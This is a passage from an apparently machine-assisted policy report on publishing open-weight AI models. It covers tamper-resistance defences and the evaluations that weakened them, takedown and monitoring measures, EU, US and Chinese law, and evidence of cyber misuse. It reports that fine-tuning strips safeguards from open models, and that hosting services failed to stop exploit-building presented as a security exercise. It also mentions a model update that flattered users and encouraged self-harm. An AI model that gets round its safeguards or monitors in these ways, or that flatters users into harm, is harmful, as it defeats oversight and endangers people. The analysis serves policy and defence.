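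| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

TAR seemed to block most of the attacks, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about 11 points. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that it was weaker against some attacks that differed from those used in its training.

#### Evaluations that weakened the claim

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined several of these methods and warned against relying on them. Such defences are very hard to test, and they found that an evaluation can easily make one look more durable than it is. They advised researchers to claim durability only against the specific attacks they had tested.

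Two years after TAR's release, Hossain and colleagues tested the model its developers had published. It scored about 18 per cent on a hard general test, compared with 45 per cent for the unprotected Llama model, partly because it did not always give answers in the requested format. TAR lowered the worst score for harmful compliance by only 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale.

They also applied TAR and six other defences to three models each. Some badly damaged the model, and others made almost no difference after a strong attack. None resisted all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

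The results were better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the training examples were harmful. After tuning, a method called Booster reduced harmful compliance from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Methods like this might help a company that fine-tunes a model on a dataset with a few bad examples, but they don't justify publishing a model that a determined attacker could make dangerous use of.

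Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but even the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them. The number of steps may also matter less as AI improves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if a capable AI assistant can do an attacker's engineering, a safeguard mainly raises the cost of the attack. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is more hopeful but still describes built-in safeguards for open weights as early-stage.

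Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 for these methods. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, none mentioned training the weights to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss reported tests of a deliberately altered model. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

### Protection outside the weights

Other measures act on the people and services around a model. They don't depend on the weights being hard to modify, but each covers only some users or some of the harm.

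| Measure | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Flaws that they find and fix before release | Systems without the fixes; dangers that have no quick fix |
| Monitoring by hosting services | Accounts, prompts and answers on that service | Copies that people run themselves |
| Removal of altered copies | Public download pages | Files that people already have or share privately |
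| Incident reporting | Harm that someone notices and connects to a model | Hidden misuse; damage already done |

Early access works best as a defence against hacking, because programmers can fix software flaws. Z.ai offered it with GLM-5.3, and Anthropic offered it with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the following months even with Anthropic's programme in place. A few weeks of early access would achieve much less against a model that helps with biological weapons, since vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop than software updates.

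Companies that host open-weight models can check customers' identities, screen their requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. These measures cover a larger share of users when a model is too big for most people to run themselves. They don't cover an attacker who has enough hardware to run the model, and a company that only rents out GPUs doesn't normally see what its customers ask a model.

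Websites that distribute models can take down versions that break their rules, but they have to find them first. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that violate their policies. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other, but checking a whole platform would take millions of comparisons, and current methods have trouble with models that combine several parents. Hidden marks in the weights can also help identify a model, but ordinary fine-tuning or compression can make them undetectable. Removal is still worthwhile because it makes altered models harder for casual users to find.

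Incident reports let developers and defenders learn from past harm. If the model is hosted, the developer can also fix it. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. When a report concerns an open-weight model, the developer can still warn users and change its plans for the next release, but it depends on victims, hosting companies and investigators to identify the model involved.

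## Meeting the law when releasing weights

The European Union and California require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Most other legal duties for a developer who releases weights depend on how much computation went into the model, what its licence allows and where people can get it. This was the position in December 2026:

| Place | Law in force | Voluntary schemes | Proposed or not yet in force |
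|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act duties for general-purpose models, with a partial exemption for open-source ones | Code of practice for showing compliance | |
| United States (federal) | No general duty to test or license a model before release | Early government access and testing; a White House accord | A federal framework law; disclosure of Chinese models |
| California | SB 53, for models above 10²⁶ operations | | |
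| New York | | | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
| China | Rules for AI services offered to the public in mainland China | | Reported limits on overseas access to the most advanced models |

### The European Union's duties and the open-source exemption

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. In guidelines published that July, the European Commission (2025) explained which models and developers the rules cover. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as playing chess, does not count. An 8-billion-parameter model that a university trained on 160 billion tokens would be well below the threshold, at about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, while BLOOM would be at about four times the threshold.

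Posting weights on a public website for free can count as placing a model on the EU market, even if the developer is outside the EU. The developer who uploads the model is responsible for it, not the website that hosts the files.

An open-source release removes some of the duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model that qualifies | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
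| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy and the summary are still required because published weights reveal little about the text a model learned from. The policy has to cover owners who opt out of having their work used for training. The Apertus team, for example, left out websites that had opted out. Ai2 would need to publish a summary even though it released Olmo 3's exact training text.

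Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, into compliance. They don't have to retrain these models if that is impossible or disproportionately hard, but they must explain the gaps.

### How a developer can lose the exemption

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must also let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. The release does not have to meet the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition.

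| Licence term | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer and keep the licence notice | Keeps it |
| Users must share altered versions on the same terms | Keeps it |
| Specific, proportionate limits on dangerous uses | Can keep it |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Loses it |
| Extra permission above a certain number of users | Loses it |
| A separate licence for some commercial uses | Loses it |

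The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 therefore qualifies. The licences on Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open probably don't, because they require large hosting businesses to get the developer's permission. GLM-5.3 is a closer case, because Z.ai could present its security review for hosts with very high revenue as a safety measure. But the Commission accepts safety limits only if they rest on objective criteria and don't unfairly target certain users, and a host's revenue is a poor measure of the danger it poses. BLOOM's list of banned uses rules it out under the stricter definitions, but it might still qualify here if the Commission sees the list as a proportionate response to serious risks.

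A developer also loses the exemption by making money from access to the model. That includes charging businesses while letting academics use it for free, requiring users to buy a support contract, and hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows advertisements. The developer can still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the model remains free and usable without them.

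Collecting personal data can count as payment too. A laboratory may check users' identities for security before a download if it doesn't discriminate, for example by country. If it also uses their details for marketing, it risks losing the exemption.

A developer that loses the exemption can still legally release its model, but it has to write the two sets of documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. For a large company this is a modest expense, so a restrictive licence may still be worth it.

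### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

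A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because teams plan large runs in advance, the deadline can pass before training finishes or even starts.

The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence. This argument should become easier to make for a model just above 10²⁵, since the best models keep improving and the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 was already 50 times the threshold in 2025. Promising good safeguards won't get the classification dropped, because the Commission considers safeguards a way to manage the risk.

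The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, but some of its duties are hard to apply to open weights. The developer must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life, and the Commission can require it to recall the model, but neither measure affects copies that other people already have. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on the assessment it makes before publication.

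### A run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, uses 63 times the threshold compute for a general-purpose model and 63 per cent of the threshold for systemic risk. If the laboratory publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 and charges nothing, it needs only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

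The laboratory should count more than the main run before relying on this. Including attention's comparisons between tokens would raise the total to at most 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning and generating artificial training text also count towards the 10²⁵ threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing 4.6 trillion tokens with a dense 405-billion-parameter model would use up the 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations that remain before attention is counted. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 8.8 trillion tokens would also use them up.

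Later work also counts toward the threshold, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as one model, including versions released after the first. A developer that repeatedly improves one base model with reinforcement learning could cross the threshold without starting a new pretraining run. Keeping a running total from the start is much easier than reconstructing it later.

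### Fine-tuning another developer's model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the change took more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about 1/50,000 of that.

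SEA-LION's adaptation of Llama 3.1 70B, with 200 billion tokens of further pretraining, would also be far below the threshold. It took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, or 1.3 per cent of the original training. But if a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. SEA-LION used more than twice the lower of these, which is about 3.3 × 10²². Developers can spare others this problem by publishing how many operations their training took.

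A company that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the additional duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, the longest attacks on the filtered models used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. The Commission calls its one-third rule indicative, so it could in principle hold someone responsible for a small but dangerous change. It hasn't said how it would decide such a case.

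Anyone who builds the model into a product may have separate duties for that product. Since August 2026, for example, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act that year delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date (law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with less than €500 million in revenue.

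Large fines are unlikely to be the first response. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. It can then demand information, test a model, require changes, issue fines or restrict the model's sale. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice as a simple way to show that they comply. Those who don't sign have to explain what they do instead and can expect more questions.

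### Federal policy in the United States

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before publishing weights. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which required officials to set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

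Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using the scheme to require a licence for publishing a model.

At a meeting on 4 August, the White House showed companies a testing framework based on this order. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) similarly reported that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but that officials might later ask to review an open-weight model that makes a breakthrough. Two people who attended the meeting described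 the exclusion as temporary, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026).

A developer can't check any of this against an official text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September. A laboratory whose model is good at hacking should therefore ask the government whether it wants to test the model before the weights are published.

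"Voluntary" may also overstate how much choice companies have. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies have little room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in a model. Gao reports that in June the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic take two closed models offline. The government would gain much less from such an order if thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

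On 29 September, six companies signed a broader set of commitments, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include Meta, NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI, which have all published the weights of some models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board-level reviews. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

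Legislation had stalled by then. Trump opposed a federal law, and Congress could not agree on one. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that a draft executive order to create a public-private body to supervise releases had also stalled.

### California and New York

California and New York have passed similar laws on the largest models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. Their changes removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

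| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
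| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law exempts open weights. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets others use, modify or copy it, so publishing the weights counts. By the time it releases the weights, the developer must have published a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for such risks, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased weights from theft.

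These are duties to disclose and report, and a developer that meets them can still publish a risky model. The incident rules are harder to follow for open weights, because the developer may learn of an incident only from the news. The developer should at least give outsiders an easy way to report harm and assign someone to judge whether an incident must be reported to the state.

The 70-billion-parameter example falls far outside both laws, since their 10²⁶ threshold is about 16 times its training computation. Meta easily meets the revenue test, but whether Muse Spark Open is covered depends on its training computation. SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training together with that used for later changes, so it could be read as covering a company that only lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model. Such a company should get legal advice before publishing its version.

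Federal law could still override the state rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from June that would temporarily block certain state AI laws, but Congress had not passed it by the end of September. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, though that case does not directly concern SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

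### Chinese models in American companies

Private American companies can still use Chinese open-weight models, though officials spent the second half of 2026 debating how to discourage it. Much of the debate concerned distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen American intellectual property in this way. Hess reported that by late August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite objections from NVIDIA and other technology companies.

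In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). The advisory does not stop anyone from using the models. Reuters noted in November that distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

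The government then held back from stronger action. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List over distillation. That list restricts Americans' exports to a company but not their downloads from it, so Americans can still use GLM-5.3 even though its developer, Z.ai, has been listed since January 2025. Treasury sanctions could go further by banning payments to a developer, including the licence fees that Moonshot may charge large hosts.

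Government work is the main exception. The defence law Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems and bars contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Contractors have to check their agreements, since other agencies and several states have their own rules.

The newest idea is to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November. One aim is to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that would anger businesses or Beijing. Reuters' three sources did not make clear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service,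 said it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers.

Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to equipment from the telecoms company Huawei, which Congress paid billions of dollars to replace after small American carriers had installed it. They argued that a model may be harder to remove because people can adapt and rename it without mentioning where it came from. Their recommendations include supporting American alternatives, finding out where Chinese models are used and penalising illicit distillation. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or the administration acts on them.

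A company that uses or fine-tunes a Chinese model can easily record which model and version it started from, the model's licence and where the model runs. It would need these records to answer customers' questions, comply with a disclosure rule or replace the model quickly.

### China's rules on services and published weights

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exclude research and development that doesn't involve such a service. Publishing weights for people abroad therefore appears to fall outside them. A company that uses the same weights to run a public chatbot in China is responsible for what the chatbot writes. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register the service. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated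 content.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, companies that build public services on another developer's model are to choose one that the authorities have registered. This makes it hard to use a foreign open-weight model for a public service in China, though researchers can download and study it.

The service rules can still affect people abroad. Chinese developers train their models to avoid topics that the authorities consider sensitive, and some of this avoidance remains in the released weights. The American company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to remove it and published the resulting model in February 2025.

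China's government has mostly encouraged open releases. The House committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. No such restriction appears to have taken effect by December 2026, and Moonshot and Z.ai both published leading models over the summer. If Beijing restricts access, foreign users could keep the weights they already have but might not get the next version.

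## Weighing the case for and against open weights

Most developers can legally publish their weights, but people in the field disagree about whether they should. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a more cautious approach, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

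### The case for openness

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the OLMo models, argues for openness mainly on scientific grounds. In his October lecture, he said that openness had led to much of the recent progress in AI, and that the US is losing its hold on the scientific community by keeping models closed. With the weights, researchers can remove a model's safeguards or study its internal activity, which hosted services seldom allow. Britain's AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

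A developer could instead give its weights only to vetted researchers, but it would then choose who examines its model. A stronger reply is that much of this research doesn't need the newest models, since most of the experiments on filtering and tamper resistance used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Local control matters most to people who handle sensitive data. After the attack on its systems, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with a commercial hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sending the logs or any passwords to another company, as DeepLearning.AI's *when guardrails go wrong* reports. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* names privacy and control among the main reasons for adopting open models.

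Hosted services can meet some of these needs by contract. Mozilla lists standard security certifications and agreements not to keep customers' data among the advantages of closed models. Other uses need only a small model. Mozilla gives the example of a program that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves and runs on a farmer's phone without a signal. Publishing a model like that does not justify publishing one that is very good at hacking.

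Open models are also cheaper. On 1 September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, at 60 per cent of the price. But attackers pay less too. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The work of running an open model can also cancel part of the saving for ordinary businesses. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

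The defensive argument for open weights is that far more people protect computer systems than attack them. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders have more GPUs and can check their software before they release it. He thinks defenders have more to gain from AI because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. He acknowledges that this depends on how quickly defenders act. His argument also supports wide, monitored access to closed models, which he recommends alongside more open releases.

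Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that government limits on access could strengthen a few companies and agencies while drawing money away from repairing vulnerable systems.

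Publishing a model's weights helps people use that model more than it helps them build the next one. The companies with large clusters still decide what to publish, and Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. In a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Seger and her co-authors argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release, and that developers could achieve many of the benefits of openness in other ways.

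Usage figures give some support to Huang's call for more American open models. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. This is a good reason for American developers to publish strong models, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to publish.

### The case for caution

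Amodei told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that a developer can monitor the use of a model it controls and can change or withdraw the model, but loses these powers once it releases the model. Anthropic screens requests to its own models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can close accounts.

An attacker can work for weeks undetected if no one monitors how the model is used. Saxe pointed out in his June essay that GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200 GPUs "in a warehouse somewhere". At $3 per GPU per hour, that would cost $24 an hour. He expected criminals to start selling access to private copies, just as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

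Monitoring catches less misuse than people who make this argument sometimes imply. A research team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through several hosting services, including Z.ai's own, to build attacks on a web browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that none of the services stopped the team. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but it otherwise looked like a real attack.

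Released weights can't be recalled, so a mistake is permanent. The damage may shrink as defences improve and newer models replace the old one. GPT-2, for example, is no longer a common worry. This is more reassuring for hacking than for biological threats, where defences take far longer to develop.

The last argument against releasing weights is that it makes AI development harder to slow down. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he has also warned against publishing the weights of very powerful ones. If governments agreed that a line of development was too dangerous, they could order a few companies to stop and take their hosted models offline, but they could not stop everyone who had already downloaded the weights from training them further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much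 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, so a pause on pretraining would not prevent people who have the weights from making similar improvements.

Chip controls would still limit what most of these groups could do. Closed developers have the most advanced models, so a pause would have to start with them. But if the pause covered only them, open-weight models would probably match the strongest closed ones within months.

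### Commercial interests

Like NVIDIA's open training code, open models help the company sell computers, so Huang has a commercial interest in them. In his lecture, Lambert lists a similar motive for other large companies, which want to "commoditize their complements". A complement is something people use together with a company's product. If good models are free, people have more to spend on chips, cloud services or whatever else the company sells.

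Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite interest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, which they put at over $65 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with strong hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Restrictions on such models would protect both companies' sales.

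Individuals have interests too. Lambert says he chose open models partly because they offered a distinctive career to someone outside the leading companies. Such interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to give extra weight to measurements by people who sell neither models nor chips.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

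The answer depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Kimi had not caught up by the stricter rule, but it could have by the looser one because the margins of error overlap.

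Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A model's score is the time a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length doubled every 5.5 months. Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models could do tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long. When the best closed model manages a 12-hour task, an open one manages about 7 hours. The figure for open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months, but Epoch's average for early 2026 was slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

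The newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different combined index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

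Hugging Face's March review of open models (2026) mainly covers activity on the company's website. Downloads show which models people choose, not how capable those models are.

The gap is wider on some skills than others. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 to OpenAI's 88.8 on tasks in a computer terminal. On professional work graded by experts, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer Claude's answer about 63 per cent of the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 in hacking than the four months that the US testing centre CAISI had estimated.

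Most of these figures probably understate the gap, because closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. DeepSeek itself put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

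| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Private and public benchmarks | 8 to 10 months and 4 to 6 months |

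The gap between open and closed models is a poor measure of absolute danger, because open models keep improving even when the gap stays the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the gap in hacking had stayed roughly the same since July. In the meantime, an open-weight model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

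### Time for defenders, or proof that withholding fails

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have an open model that finds the same ones. Uren (2026), by contrast, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public achieved little if anyone can download a similar model a few months later.

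Both sides accept the same facts but differ over how much a few months are worth. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and 140 days later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar skill at building exploits. If programmers fix half of the remaining flaws each month, about 4 per cent are left after 140 days. If they fix only a tenth each month, more than 60 per cent are left. Withholding weights therefore helps much more if defenders use the time well, and it helps little against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

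The calculation is different for a developer whose model is the best open one but not the best overall. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, attackers would probably have had to wait only about ten weeks, until 4 November, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. One such developer acting alone can delay attackers by weeks, but a longer delay would require all the main open-weight developers to wait, and they compete with one another in several countries.

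### Evidence of harm since GLM-5.3

Criminals were interested in open models before GLM-5.3 came out. In June, Axios reported that hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, though the discussions don't show that anyone used it in an attack. In August, Axios reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

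On 6 October, six weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that there was little public evidence of much change. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April.

His evidence makes an immediate disaster unlikely, but it can't rule out smaller harm. Investigators usually see the damage and some of the attacker's code, not the model that wrote it, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no records with a hosting company. Suppose investigators publicly trace 5 per cent of attacks to a particular model within six weeks. If criminals had carried out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3, there would be a 60 per cent chance that investigators had publicly traced none of them to the model in that time (0.95¹⁰). With 100 attacks, the chance would be below 1 per cent.

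Lambert partly changed his mind within the month. There were so many reports of critical software flaws in late October that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word. He now expected an expensive change in how the industry handles software. But a reported flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. Defenders find many of these flaws, often with closed models, and a surge in reports may even mean that repairs are under way.

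When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix appears in the public code before it reaches users. In tests at the end of October, Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 this code and up to 48 hours to exploit the flaws in the current version. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The resulting web page would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox.

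Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, although the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. Lambert notes that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page and then use the stolen files. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders.

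The strongest evidence of real misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It reported on 24 November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

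The NCSC can see attacks that victims never make public, so this is good evidence that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks depended on them. The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but better tools and resold access may explain much of it, and some of the attackers might have managed without open weights. Attacks that are "not novel" can still be harmful, and they do more damage when they arrive before a company has installed the fix.

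### The record of earlier predictions

Warnings about AI releases have often been right about what a model could do and less reliable about what people would do with it.

| Date | Prediction | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI: people might use the full GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| April 2026 | Podcast host Rob Wiblin: Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster" | Attackers have had GLM-5.3, with similar skill at building exploits, since August; attacks have increased, but nobody has publicly tied a disaster to it |
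| June 2026 | Saxe: criminals will sell access to private copies of open models | The NCSC reports the use of open models and resold access, but not clearly this trade |
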